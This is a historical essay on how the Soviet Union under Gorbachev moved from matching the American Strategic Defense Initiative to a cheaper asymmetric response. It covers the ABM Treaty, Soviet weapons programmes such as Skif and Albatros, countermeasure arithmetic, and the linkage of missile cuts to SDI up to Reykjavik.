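# Gorbachev's asymmetric response to SDI and the Soviet exit from the arms race

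## The nuclear balance in 1983 and how the Soviet Union chose its weapons

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was an American research programme into defences against ballistic missiles, partly based in space. President Ronald Reagan announced it in March 1983, and for the next four years it was one of the most contentious issues between the United States and the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary of the Communist Party in March 1985, and the Soviet leadership under him at first approved a large programme to match SDI. In 1986 and 1987 it turned to an asymmetric response, which means defeating a rival's system with different, cheaper measures, such as decoys or faster-burning missiles. It also signed a treaty under which it destroyed more missiles than the United States did, and it cut some of its forces without a treaty.

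Together these decisions took the Soviet Union out of the arms race. A state exits an arms race when it stops matching its rival's additions and reduces its own forces. This is much less than disarmament, and the Soviet Union kept a large nuclear deterrent until it dissolved. The American and Soviet arsenals together peaked at about 60,000 warheads in 1986, according to *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat* (von Hippel, 2026). Strategic warheads, those that could reach the other superpower's homeland, made up a little over a third of that total, with about 12,000 on the American side and about 10,000 on the Soviet side in 1985. The strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, still allowed each side 6,000.

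### Assured retaliation and the trouble with a partial defence

The two countries deterred each other through assured retaliation, the ability to strike back with unacceptable force after absorbing a first nuclear strike. While both had it, neither could gain by attacking first, and a lead of a few thousand warheads changed little. Soviet military writers used "parity" in roughly this sense. *Soviet Views on SDI* (FitzGerald 1987) examined publications that the Soviet authorities intended for domestic readers and found that parity meant a shared capacity for an annihilating counterstrike. After a speech by Leonid Brezhnev at Tula in January 1977, the same writers used "superiority" for the ability to strike first and escape that counterstrike, and held that neither side could attain it.

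Soviet leaders also had private reasons to believe that a nuclear war could not be won. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarises interviews that the Pentagon contractor BDM held with former Soviet defence officials. One general remembered a 1972 exercise at which the leadership heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet people and destroy 85 percent of industry. Brezhnev trembled when the exercise required him to push a button. A Defence Ministry study had already concluded in 1968 that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it launched first.

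Although a missile defence only stops weapons that someone else has fired, it can be of real use to the side that attacks first, even if it is too weak to protect anyone from a full attack. Suppose a country has 10,000 warheads and its rival builds a defence that can stop 1,000 of them. If the country launches everything, 9,000 get through. If the rival strikes first and destroys 85 percent of the force on the ground, 1,500 warheads remain, the defence stops 1,000 and 500 arrive. Five hundred warheads would still wreck a large country, so the argument is partly about confidence. Military planners have to consider what a rival might risk in a crisis and how much its defence may improve.

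American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* cites a 1983 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. The agencies doubted that Moscow would have much confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but they expected it to value them against a retaliatory force that a Soviet strike had already weakened. On the Soviet side, A. G. Arbatov, an arms specialist at a Moscow institute, argued in 1984, in a passage FitzGerald quotes, that defences serve aggression once they can neutralise the victim's counterstrike.

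Soviet statements of this kind were also propaganda, and FitzGerald observes that the campaign against SDI left out nearly everything the Soviet military was doing in space. The BDM interviews are better evidence that the fear was genuine. Virtually all the officials interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

### The ABM Treaty

Richard Nixon and Brezhnev had written this reasoning into law in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In Article I, as given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each side agreed not to defend its national territory or prepare a base for such a defence. Article III allowed each side two local defences, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors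 at each. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each, and the Soviet Union chose Moscow.

Article V, which mattered most for SDI, prohibited developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. The two governments also agreed to discuss how to limit any future defences based on "other physical principles".

The treaty also linked limits on defences to limits on offensive weapons. In the preamble both governments called limits on defences "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms", and in Article XI they undertook to keep negotiating about offensive weapons. A country that faces a growing defence can restore its power to retaliate by building more missiles to overwhelm it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains, and for the same reason it will hesitate to give missiles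 up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative records that Soviet negotiators initially wanted to discuss only defences, while the Americans insisted on including offensive weapons. In the 1980s, however, Moscow made the link a condition, refusing to cut missiles unless Washington also accepted limits on SDI.

Either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, so Soviet planners had to allow for an American withdrawal.

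### Reagan's proposal and the breakdown of talks

In his televised address of 23 March 1983, *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) asked whether people might live securely without relying on the threat of retaliation, and called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He ordered only a long-term research and development programme, consistent with the ABM Treaty, and warned that it might not reach its goal before the end of the century. Meanwhile the United States would maintain its deterrent and modernise its offensive forces. Reagan conceded that people could see defences, if paired with offensive systems, as "fostering an aggressive policy".

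The Defense Department set up an office to run SDI in 1984, and only then did the scale of the programme become clear. Its planners wanted a defence in several layers, each of which would thin out the attack before it reached the next:

- The boost phase comes first, while a missile's engines are still burning. The missile is easy to see and still carries all its warheads, as many as ten on some types, so a single hit destroys them all. The attacker's launch sites lie deep inside its own territory, which is why the planners looked to weapons in orbit.
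- In midcourse the warheads coast through space, along with any decoys that the missile has released. The defence must tell one from the other.
- In the last minutes, interceptors on the ground engage whatever has come through.

The programme studied lasers, particle beams and interceptor missiles on satellites for the early layers, and the sensors and computers to direct them. Most of this existed only as research. Laboratory work could comply with the ABM Treaty, but testing a space-based component would conflict with Article V. The boundary between research and testing later became the main obstacle at the 1986 Reykjavik summit.

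Yuri Andropov, then general secretary, replied in *Pravda* four days after the speech. He argued that the United States was perfecting its offensive forces for a first strike and that adding a defence was "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". Other American programmes of the time help explain his reply. Since the late 1970s the United States had been modernising its strategic missiles, making them better able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. It was also about to station Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Western Europe, where they could, in theory, hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Reagan had offered in 1981 to cancel the deployment if Moscow dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles, including the SS-20, but the two sides had not agreed. Podvig writes that the Soviet Union saw all these steps as a coordinated attempt to overturn the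 existing balance.

American missiles began to arrive in Europe in late 1983, and the Soviet delegations walked out of the arms talks. They did not agree to return until November 1984, when they accepted parallel negotiations on space weapons, strategic forces and intermediate-range forces.

SDI's role in the breakdown is open to dispute. Von Hippel writes that the strategic arms talks stalled after Reagan announced it. Podvig, working from Soviet documents, found that the political leaders, the military and the defence industry had not yet grasped how large the programme would be. Even the Soviet draft treaty against space weapons of August 1983, and the moratorium on anti-satellite tests that Andropov's government declared with it, continued earlier efforts and were not a direct response to SDI. The timing of the walkout fits Podvig's account better. The missiles in Europe were the immediate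 cause of the crisis, and SDI made it worse.

### Who decided on Soviet weapons

Outsiders at the time knew very little about how Moscow chose its weapons. In a study of the Soviet Defence Council, Jones (1984) listed the obvious questions about the council's standing, membership and procedures, and admitted that for most of them "we really don't know". Much more has come out since, a good part of it through Vitaly Katayev, a missile designer who joined the Central Committee's defence department in the mid-1970s. He left a memoir and the collection of official papers from which Podvig worked. The following outline draws on his account and two reference pages, FAS's *Defense Council* and FAS's *Military Industrial Commission*.

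| Body | Part in a weapons decision |
|---|---|
| Design bureaus | Conceived and designed new weapons |
| Nine defence ministries | Ran the bureaus and factories and put forward programmes. General Machine Building handled missiles and spacecraft; Radio Industry handled missile defence and early warning |
| Ministry of Defence and its General Staff | Requested weapons, set technical requirements and planned the forces |
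| Military Industrial Commission | Reviewed proposals for technical feasibility, coordinated research and production, and mediated between the ministries and the political leaders |
| Central Committee defence department | Supervised weapons production for the party and helped to prepare arms control positions |
| Defence Council | Took the highest decisions on national security, with the general secretary in the chair |
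| Politburo | Held final political authority as the party's ruling committee |

Proposals generally moved up this list. A design bureau and its ministry proposed a project, the Military Industrial Commission examined it, and the political leadership approved it, usually in a joint decision of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet. A typical example is Kontakt, an anti-satellite rocket designed for launch from a MiG-31 fighter. The United States tested a similar weapon twice in 1984, and two weeks after the second test the Soviet Union decided to begin work on Kontakt. In Podvig's account, the defence industry relied on an argument that had worked before, that the Soviet Union had to have systems like those of the United States, and so had no need to mention SDI.

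The former officials whom BDM interviewed said that the Defence Council and the Defence Ministry under Brezhnev rubber-stamped the proposals of the heads of the military industries, who delivered more weapons than the armed services had asked for and some that the services did not want. Rival bureaus built different missiles for the same mission. One Central Committee official recalled that a few party secretaries and the defence minister chose the SS-20 among themselves, without expert advice and after much urging from the bureaus and factories. That minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had made his career running the defence industry, and General Makhmut Gareev later said that with his appointment the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

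According to Katayev, the defence industry had to raise its total output by at least 2 to 3 percent every year, so factories kept making a weapon after the military had enough of it. Plants sometimes received orders mainly to keep their workers busy. He writes that nobody tried to work out how many weapons the army needed.

Retired officers have an obvious motive for blaming industry, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the BDM study, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had set the size of Soviet nuclear forces. Much of the testimony also concerns Brezhnev's last years, when he was sick and others took over decisions he had left unmade. Documents from the mid-1980s nevertheless support the testimony. Podvig found that political and military leaders' worries about the destabilising effect of missile defences played essentially no role when the industry drew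 up its answer to SDI, because its procedures did not normally take such things into account.

Separate bodies handled arms control. From 1969 a Politburo commission, the Big Five, supervised negotiations with the United States; Savel'yev and Detinov (1995) describe it in *The Big Five* from their own experience of the process. Below it was the Little Five, which CNA (2024), an American research organisation, describes as the mechanism for coordination among the agencies. These bodies brought diplomats and soldiers together, but not on an equal footing. In a discussion whose transcript the National Security Archive has published, a former party secretary recalled that when a military expert explained what a particular missile was worth, a civilian could say little because he had no argument against the claim.

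Political leaders got independent advice on weapons only if a general secretary sought it. The people who understood a weapon worked for the bureau that wanted to build it, the ministry above that bureau or the armed forces, and all of them had signed undertakings not to discuss their work. Brezhnev did seek advice to some extent, relying on Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, who opposed heavy spending on missile defence. After Reagan's speech, the Military Industrial Commission appointed a panel under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess lasers and other beam weapons. The panel, which included scientists and representatives of the military and the industry, judged that even prototype weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. The defence industry nevertheless proposed a programme to match SDI, and the leadership approved it in July 1985.

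## Two Soviet programmes: matching SDI and defeating it cheaply

On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved two large research and development programmes, code-named D-20 and SK-1000. Together they explored a layered missile defence with elements on the ground and in orbit. This was a symmetric response, in which the Soviet Union set out to build the same kind of system as the United States.

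The decision's stated aim, in the wording Podvig found among Katayev's papers, was only to create "a technical and technological base" by 1995, in case deploying such a defence became necessary.

### What the matching programmes contained

The Ministry of Radio Industry was responsible for D-20, which centred on the defence of Moscow that the ABM Treaty allowed. The ministry had to prepare a new version of that defence, the A-135, for tests in 1987 and design two successors by 1988. The plans also covered the country's "main administrative centers and military objects". Deploying a defence that broad would have conflicted with the treaty.

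The ministry also worked on short-range systems to protect missile silos and other military sites. One, the mobile S-550, grew out of a project of the early 1960s and was planned for deployment in 1992. Another, Sambo, would have fired metal rods at a warhead just above its target. Intercepting so late makes the warhead easier to hit, but the silo still has to withstand a nuclear explosion close by. The rest of D-20 was research into large computers, new interceptors, ground-based beam weapons and sensors that could tell warheads from decoys.

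SK-1000 came closer to Reagan's vision. The Ministry of General Machine Building ran it and, according to *The strategic offense initiative?* (Westwick, 2008), pushed hard for a space programme to match SDI. The ministry's Energia design bureau had drawn up plans for armed stations in orbit, including one to strike targets on the ground. Most of SK-1000 was research, some of it into beam weapons that could hit missiles while their engines burned. The most advanced part was a group of anti-satellite weapons: Skif, a laser in orbit; Kaskad, a spacecraft armed with interceptors; Kamin, a space mine; and Naryad-V, an interceptor that would ride on a converted ballistic missile.

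Much of this predated SDI. Skif and Kaskad dated from 1976, and the government first approved the A-135 in 1978. SK-1000 also covered nearly every launcher and satellite programme in the country, including the Energiya heavy rocket, the Buran space shuttle and the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that the industry bundled these with the response to SDI to get more reliable access to resources. The size of SK-1000 is therefore a poor measure of the Soviet response to SDI.

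In public, Soviet officials denied that they would copy the Americans. Lambeth (1986) collected such denials in *The Soviet Union and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a study for the US Air Force. In June 1985, for example, General Nikolai Chervov of the General Staff told American reporters that Moscow would not "ape the United States". In December, five months after the leadership had approved D-20 and SK-1000, the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told a Moscow news conference that the Soviet Union was not getting involved in "adventures" like Star Wars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to 'Star Wars'*. These statements were misleading in 1985, although they turned out to be a fair forecast of Soviet policy.

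The Soviet leadership approved a programme that its own scientists had reason to doubt. The Soviet Union had already tried to build lasers for missile defence in the 1970s, under a programme called Terra-3, but gave up in 1978 because the lasers could not destroy a warhead. Velikhov's panel did not expect even prototype beam weapons before about 2000. This forecast was a reason not to panic, but it gave the leadership little reason to stop research, and internal reports recommended continuing it. Those recommendations may have helped the industry make its case.

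The timing also favoured the industry. Washington was openly debating whether to stop observing SALT II, the 1979 agreement that limited strategic missiles and bombers, and arms control as a whole seemed to Moscow to be collapsing. The industry had a plan ready for the Politburo, while leaders who worried about the effects of missile defences had no worked-out alternative.

### What happened to Skif

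The Skif laser shows how quickly the programme lost its political support. Its designers originally wanted to put a laser in orbit that could destroy satellites, and to have the Buran shuttle refuel and repair it. By 1984 they had produced no hardware, because no suitable laser existed. The ministry then ordered a demonstration spacecraft, Skif-D, with a laser from an airborne programme. That laser reportedly produced about one megawatt and could not have served as an anti-satellite weapon. For comparison, Westwick's example of an orbiting laser that might destroy a rising missile has a power of 25 megawatts.

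The July 1985 decision brought the first flight forward from late 1987 to 1986. To meet that date, the engineers would have to launch Skif-DM, a mock-up with little working equipment on board. The government also moved up the first launch of Energiya, the rocket that would carry it. The industry gave both projects high priority because an early launch, even without a working laser, would show that it could build complex systems in space and so justify the rest of the matching programme.

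The schedule slipped anyway, and the mock-up acquired real equipment. By the autumn of 1986 it had a radar and a low-power laser for tracking, targets to release and follow, and an exhaust system that would let a future laser vent its gas without pushing the spacecraft off course.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan argued over whether the United States could test parts of SDI in space. Skif-DM was about to carry out the kind of experiments Gorbachev wanted to prohibit. In February 1987 the state commission in charge of the flight cancelled the target tracking and simulated laser firing. Westwick writes that Gorbachev himself forbade the tests at the last minute. The two accounts may describe different moments, since Gorbachev visited the launch site in May and reportedly said that such tests belonged on the ground, but by then the commission had already removed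 the experiments from the flight plan. The Politburo hesitated to launch the spacecraft at all and agreed only at the last moment.

Energiya lifted off on 15 May 1987 and performed well. The spacecraft, also called Polyus, was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tons, and engineers had strapped it to the side of the rocket because it was too big for the nose. After separating, it fired its engines while facing the wrong way and fell into the Pacific. Podvig attributes the loss to a software error in the guidance system, and Westwick to a faulty sensor. In the release reproduced in *The Polyus's flight*, the state news agency TASS presented Energiya as a launcher for scientific work and blamed the payload's on-board systems for the failure.

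Podvig thinks the failure probably spared Moscow a diplomatic setback, because even a disarmed Skif in orbit would have complicated its campaign against space weapons. By September 1987 all work on the next spacecraft had stopped, although nobody had issued an order to end it. Soviet agencies seldom cancelled programmes formally, and work usually faded as money and political backing went elsewhere.

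Historians describe the scale of the effort differently. Day and Kennedy's *Barbarian in space* quotes the space historian Asif Siddiqi, who calls it "a real space weapons program" and not a sideline. Podvig emphasises that most of the projects in the response to SDI never went beyond paper. Both descriptions fit Skif, a serious attempt to put a weapon in orbit that ended with the launch of an unarmed spacecraft. Podvig found no sign that work on SK-1000's other beam weapons continued after 1987. However, Westwick reports a Soviet test of an X-ray laser late that year, so interest in exotic weapons did not end at once.

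D-20 lost momentum in the same year for more practical reasons. The military had drawn up requirements for missile defences that no one could meet, and new estimates of what the Moscow system could do were much lower than those of 1985. The designers had also meant the A-135 to stop up to 35 Pershing II missiles, and its successor up to 80, but the coming treaty on intermediate-range missiles would remove the Pershings.

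### The turn to countermeasures

Gorbachev had begun to question the Soviet reaction to SDI well before the Skif launch. In March 1986 he asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?", according to the memoirs of his aide Anatoly Chernyaev, quoted by Westwick. He still called the programme dangerous but wanted the leadership to stop obsessing over it. By then the military had made its own studies. A group in the Air Defence Forces, for example, had presented a briefing on SDI in December 1985.

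On 14 October 1986, two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what strategic forces the country should have if the two sides agreed on reductions. It also told the military and the industry to speed up work on countermeasures to a layered American defence, especially its space-based part. The two were linked because a smaller missile force would be acceptable only if enough of its missiles could still get through the defence.

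A memorandum of January 1987 worked through four possible futures:

- Both countries kept to the ABM Treaty and SALT II.
- The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Soviet Union then left SALT II.
- Both observed the ABM Treaty and cut their offensive forces by half.
- Both cut their forces by half, and the United States then withdrew from every treaty.

The last case was the worst for Moscow, which would have been left with half its missiles and no legal limit on the defence they had to get through. Countermeasures were a precaution against that outcome.

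The Defence Council considered the resulting proposals in July 1987, and the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers approved them soon afterwards. The same two ministries shared the work. General Machine Building ran Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), which would help missiles survive an attack and penetrate a defence. Radio Industry ran Kontseptsiya-R, which would attack the satellites on which SDI depended.

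Protivodeystviye grew out of SP-2000, an existing plan to modernise the strategic forces, and did not move at the pace of an emergency programme. SP-2000 gave designers until 1988 or 1989 to submit draft designs for improved missiles and set no dates for flight tests. One of the odder projects, Podzol, would have put long-range cruise missiles on transport helicopters.

Kontseptsiya-R also consisted largely of work already in progress. It included the Kontakt anti-satellite rocket for the MiG-31 fighter and IS-MU, an upgrade of the interceptor that the Soviet Union had deployed in the early 1970s. A newer project, Amulet, would have given the Moscow missile defence a non-nuclear interceptor for hitting satellites in low orbit. The programme also included early-warning satellites and the network for tracking objects in space.

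The programmes to match SDI and to counter it therefore overlapped. Naryad-V and Skif belonged to the matching programme, but their targets included American missile-defence satellites. Mozyr, the successor to Sambo, came from D-20 and was later included in Protivodeystviye to protect missile silos. In 1987 political support shifted to different projects. Podvig attaches great weight to how specific the new package was. It listed measures that industry could carry out, mostly with proven technology, and planners had assessed them against a detailed picture of what SDI might eventually do.

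### How countermeasures defeat a layered defence

If N warheads attack a layered defence, and each of its k layers destroys a fraction p of whatever reaches it, the number that get through is:

N(1 − p)^k

For illustration, if 10,000 warheads face three layers that each stop 80 percent, the first lets 2,000 through, the second 400 and the third 80. The formula holds only if the layers fail independently and each works as well against a large attack as against a small one. Real layers may share sensors and communications, and they can run out of shots. An attacker can also look for the layer where p is cheapest to reduce.

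During the boost phase, while a missile's engines are burning, a single hit destroys its whole load. New engines that burn out sooner leave time for fewer shots, and may burn out before the missile climbs high enough for some weapons to reach it. Soviet designers considered this, and a poster in Katayev's papers shows the lowest altitudes at which interceptors, X-ray lasers and chemical lasers could destroy a missile. Protivodeystviye also included heat-absorbing material for the missile's body and a way of rotating the missile in flight so that a laser could not keep heating the same spot.

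A more ambitious idea was the "modular missile". An ordinary missile remains a single target until its upper stage starts to release warheads. The Soviet design would have put eight second stages on the large R-36M2 missile and between five and ten on the RT-23. Once the first stage dropped away, each second stage would have become a separate target, still rising under its own engine. Soviet engineers estimated that they could do this without losing much payload.

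Decoys work in midcourse because light and heavy objects follow the same path in the vacuum of space. The defence has to identify the warheads or shoot at everything. Suppose it has one interceptor for each warhead it expects, and each shot succeeds 80 percent of the time. If every warhead travels with nine convincing decoys, the interceptors can engage only one object in ten, and p for that layer falls from 0.8 to 0.08. Manoeuvring warheads and gliding vehicles also make interception harder, because the defence can no longer predict their paths.

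The last method is to attack the defence itself. Satellites follow predictable orbits, and at any moment only some of those in low orbit are above the missile fields. An attacker who destroys those few at the right time can open a gap without destroying the whole system.

With different values of p, the survivors of each layer follow from multiplying the separate fractions. These are invented values, and the last column starts from 10,000 warheads:

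| Situation | p in boost phase | p in midcourse | p in last minutes | Warheads that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Nine decoys for each warhead | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 368 |
| Decoys, and a boost phase about a third as long | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1,288 |
| Decoys, and no working satellites for the boost phase | 0 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 1,840 |

Decoys alone achieve fairly little here, because most of them are destroyed with their missiles. Lambeth warned in 1986 that adding warheads or decoys to existing missiles would not help against a defence that worked in the boost phase. He also argued that SDI would strain Soviet research because Moscow had to find an answer to every layer. The table supports him on the importance of the boost phase, but also shows why Moscow did not need to beat every layer. Its last two rows leave the final layer untouched. The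 values are also generous to the defence, because if more missiles survive the boost phase, the later layers face more objects than their designers planned for, and p falls there too.

The number of warheads that must get through a defence depends on their purpose. General Konstantin Mikhailov of the Soviet General Staff told a German newspaper in 1985 that a defence 95 percent effective would gain the United States nothing, since the 5 percent of Soviet warheads that got through could destroy it. Lambeth calls the argument flawed because it assumes that the Soviet Union would aim every warhead at cities, when many would be aimed at military targets. This objection is fair if the Soviet Union attacks first, but it has less force for assured retaliation, where planners can choose to target cities.

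A retaliatory force would also be much smaller. Of the 1,500 warheads left after a first strike in the earlier example, the undisturbed defence in the first row would let 12 through, and each layer would have more shots than it needed. Protivodeystviye therefore also aimed to help more missiles survive on the ground. The planners considered moving missiles among a larger number of shelters, strengthening silos, and building new silos 500 to 1,000 metres apart instead of the usual 6 to 10 kilometres.

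The Soviets also feared that SDI's weapons might attack targets on the ground, which decoys and faster missiles could not prevent. In a June 1985 letter to Reagan, Gorbachev called SDI a "new strategic offensive weapon" that could deliver a first strike almost instantly. Westwick argues that historians have underrated this fear and that it helps explain why the Soviets complained about SDI for so long. Two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated in 1985 that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could set cities on fire within minutes. Physicists who briefed the State Department the next year agreed that such weapons were feasible but judged them far less effective than nuclear ones. Of the two countermeasure programmes, only Kontseptsiya-R addressed the fear directly, because destroying a satellite would stop it from attacking the ground as well as from intercepting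 missiles.

### Nitze's test and the Soviet estimates

In a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985, Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions for a defence to be worth building. It had to be able to survive an attack on itself, and adding more defence had to cost less than it cost the other side to add the offence that would overcome it. The second condition concerns the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is above one, the attacker can keep adding weapons and the defender will fall further behind with each round.

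In the example above, nine decoys for each of 10,000 warheads makes 90,000 decoys. A boost-phase layer with p of 0.8 destroys 72,000 of them, so 18,000 reach midcourse, and the defender needs 18,000 more interceptors to restore the old odds. The defence passes Nitze's test if one interceptor costs less than five decoys. Without the boost-phase layer, it passes only if an interceptor costs less than one decoy. A decoy can be as simple as a metal-coated balloon, whereas an interceptor needs an engine, sensors and guidance. Unless the defence's sensors can pick out the warheads, it fails the test with or without the boost-phase layer.

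Soviet spokesmen claimed large savings. Velikhov said at the December 1985 news conference that the countermeasures would be twice as cost-effective as SDI. A public report by Soviet scientists had put their cost at perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the cost of the defence. In a television interview in late 1987, Gorbachev said that a Soviet answer would be "a hundred times cheaper", as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Researching Space Defenses, Gorbachev Says* reported. These claims vary so widely that they are better evidence of what Moscow wanted Washington to believe than of actual costs.

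An internal estimate in Katayev's papers is more useful because it was not meant to impress Americans. It indicates that all of Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 percent as much as D-20 and less than 1 percent as much as SK-1000, so SK-1000 would cost more than five times as much as D-20.

These percentages leave out Protivodeystviye, and new engines, missiles and silos would surely have cost far more than a few anti-satellite rockets. SK-1000 looks so expensive partly because it included Energiya, Buran, Mir and most of the country's satellites, which the Soviet Union would have wanted anyway. Podvig also warns that estimates of Soviet military costs are very unreliable, because nobody knows how comparable the figures for different programmes or periods are.

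The estimate does not settle Nitze's question either, because it compares the costs of two Soviet options, whereas his test compares the cost of an addition to the American defence with that of the Soviet measure that would cancel it. But the comparison between Soviet options was the relevant one for the leadership's choice in 1987. Even if the planners had underestimated the cost of Kontseptsiya-R by a factor of four, it would still have cost only a fifth as much as D-20. Podvig doubts that the matching programmes ever put a serious strain on the economy.

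### What the Soviet Union built and what survived

The Soviet Union never deployed any of the Protivodeystviye measures. They were contingency plans, for use if the talks on strategic weapons failed or if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The missile forces had also been going through a modernisation cycle since about 1983, so new features would have had to wait for the next generation of missiles in the mid-1990s. This suited the leadership, which could negotiate knowing that effective countermeasures would be ready in time, without having to pay for them yet.

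The competition for money in the late 1980s favoured projects that were practical and cheap. Three of them had reached flight tests by 1990: IS-MU, Naryad-V and a missile project called Albatros.

IS-MU and Naryad-V did much the same job for different ministries. Lambeth had expected a strong General Staff to impose a coherent response to SDI, but in this case the ministries continued to duplicate each other's work. In 1989 and 1990 the Foreign Ministry tried several times to end IS-MU in order to strengthen its position in the arms talks. The industry replied that the country would need the system to destroy SDI's satellites, or at least as a bargaining chip, and the programme continued. IS-MU entered service in April 1991, and Russia retired it in August 1993. Naryad-V could reach much higher orbits, and officials at one point discussed as many as a hundred interceptors. It made one suborbital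 test flight, in November 1990, and its upper stage later became a space booster.

Albatros began in February 1987 as an intercontinental missile with a gliding warhead. An ordinary warhead follows a high, predictable arc through space, where radars can detect it from far away. The Albatros vehicle would spend most of its flight inside the atmosphere to avoid detection and get past the defence. The industry presented it as one more way to defeat SDI. Podvig notes that its developer, NPO Mashinostroyeniya, was the only missile design bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and that Albatros was its way to get one.

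The government cancelled the missile in September 1989 but kept the glider, which flew on 28 February and 5 March 1990, according to Podvig. The break-up of the Soviet Union interrupted the tests. Russia flew the vehicle again in February 2004 as part of its response to a new American missile defence, and developed it into Avangard, which entered service in December 2019. Work on a conventional missile to replace the cancelled one led to the Topol-M, which Russia began to deploy in 1997. Both weapons derive partly from the response to SDI, which the United States had abandoned before either was deployed.

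The asymmetric response made SDI less frightening, and Podvig considers the existence of the plans extremely important in allowing the Soviet leadership to go ahead with reductions. But it was still an arms programme. Cheaper weapons would not have ended the race by themselves, and some would have given the United States new reasons to respond. Podvig argues that without practical steps towards disarmament, the two governments would have entered another round of the arms race whether or not SDI's technology worked. The Soviet Union could have deployed its anti-satellite weapons and improved missiles, and the nuclear balance would have become less stable.

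## From Reykjavik to the INF Treaty: dropping the link to SDI and accepting unequal cuts

When the Politburo ordered faster work on countermeasures in October 1986, it still demanded limits on SDI as a condition for any missile cuts. This demand, known as linkage, held up a treaty on missiles in Europe that both governments wanted and complicated the talks on strategic weapons until 1989.

### Why Moscow linked missile cuts to SDI

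Linking arms cuts to SDI had a military rationale. In the earlier example, a first strike destroyed 85 percent of a country's 10,000 warheads, and 500 of the 1,500 survivors got past a defence that could stop 1,000. If the country had already cut its force to 5,000, a strike that destroyed the same share would leave 750, and the defence could stop them all. A government that agreed to halve its strategic forces would therefore want to know what defences its rival might build later.

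This reasoning applied to any large missile defence, and Podvig found that it shaped Soviet policy before Moscow had paid much attention to SDI. At a General Staff meeting in October 1984, officials preparing to return to the arms talks considered what to do if agreement on offensive weapons came before agreement on space weapons. One suggestion was to delay carrying out the first agreement until the talks on space weapons had finished.

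Podvig concludes that Moscow saw SDI as an obstacle it had to remove before it could reduce missiles. He found no sign that Moscow ever considered giving up strategic weapons in exchange for limits on SDI. The leadership also had a domestic reason to want those limits. It doubted that it could restrain its own defence industry, which wanted to build a counterpart to SDI, and American restraint would have weakened the industry's case.

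Linkage could succeed as a bargaining tactic, though, only if Washington wanted missile cuts more than it wanted SDI. Reagan maintained that SDI was not negotiable, while the Soviet leadership wanted the cuts for its own reasons. As long as Moscow insisted on linkage, Reagan's refusal to bargain over a research programme with few results to show was enough to prevent cuts that Moscow wanted.

The military argument for linking missile cuts to SDI was weakest for intermediate-range missiles. An SS-20 in the western Soviet Union could reach London or Paris but not Washington, so giving it up would not weaken Soviet retaliation against the United States. For these missiles, the link could only serve as bargaining leverage.

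### The January 1986 plan

Gorbachev and Reagan first met in Geneva in November 1985. They endorsed the principle of halving strategic weapons and the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, but Gorbachev could not persuade Reagan to restrict SDI.

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In von Hippel's account, the United States and the Soviet Union would begin by halving the weapons that could reach each other's territory, eliminating their medium-range missiles in Europe and ending nuclear tests. By 1995 all the nuclear powers would give up their tactical weapons. Gorbachev made the deep cuts conditional on an American commitment not to test SDI's weapons in space.

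The plan came from the General Staff, whose chief, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, had drafted it with a few officers and a senior diplomat. A promise to abolish nuclear weapons in fourteen years committed the military to little in the short term, and the Soviet embassy in Washington treated the plan partly as publicity, buying a full page in the *New York Times* to print it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, told Reagan that it contained "many serious problems" but would raise hopes for Reagan's own vision of a world without nuclear weapons. The opening stages turned out to matter most, because they anticipated much of what the two countries agreed in 1987 and 1991.

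### The breakdown at Reykjavik

On 8 October 1986, three days before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that it would have to make concessions on medium-range missiles, according to an exchange that National Review reproduced from *Der Spiegel*. Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20, objected to a complete reversal but called the deployment "a major error in our European policy". Gorbachev answered that they could no longer treat security as arithmetic.

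At Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and the United States to confine SDI to the laboratory during that time. He presented the proposals as a package that Reagan had to accept as a whole.

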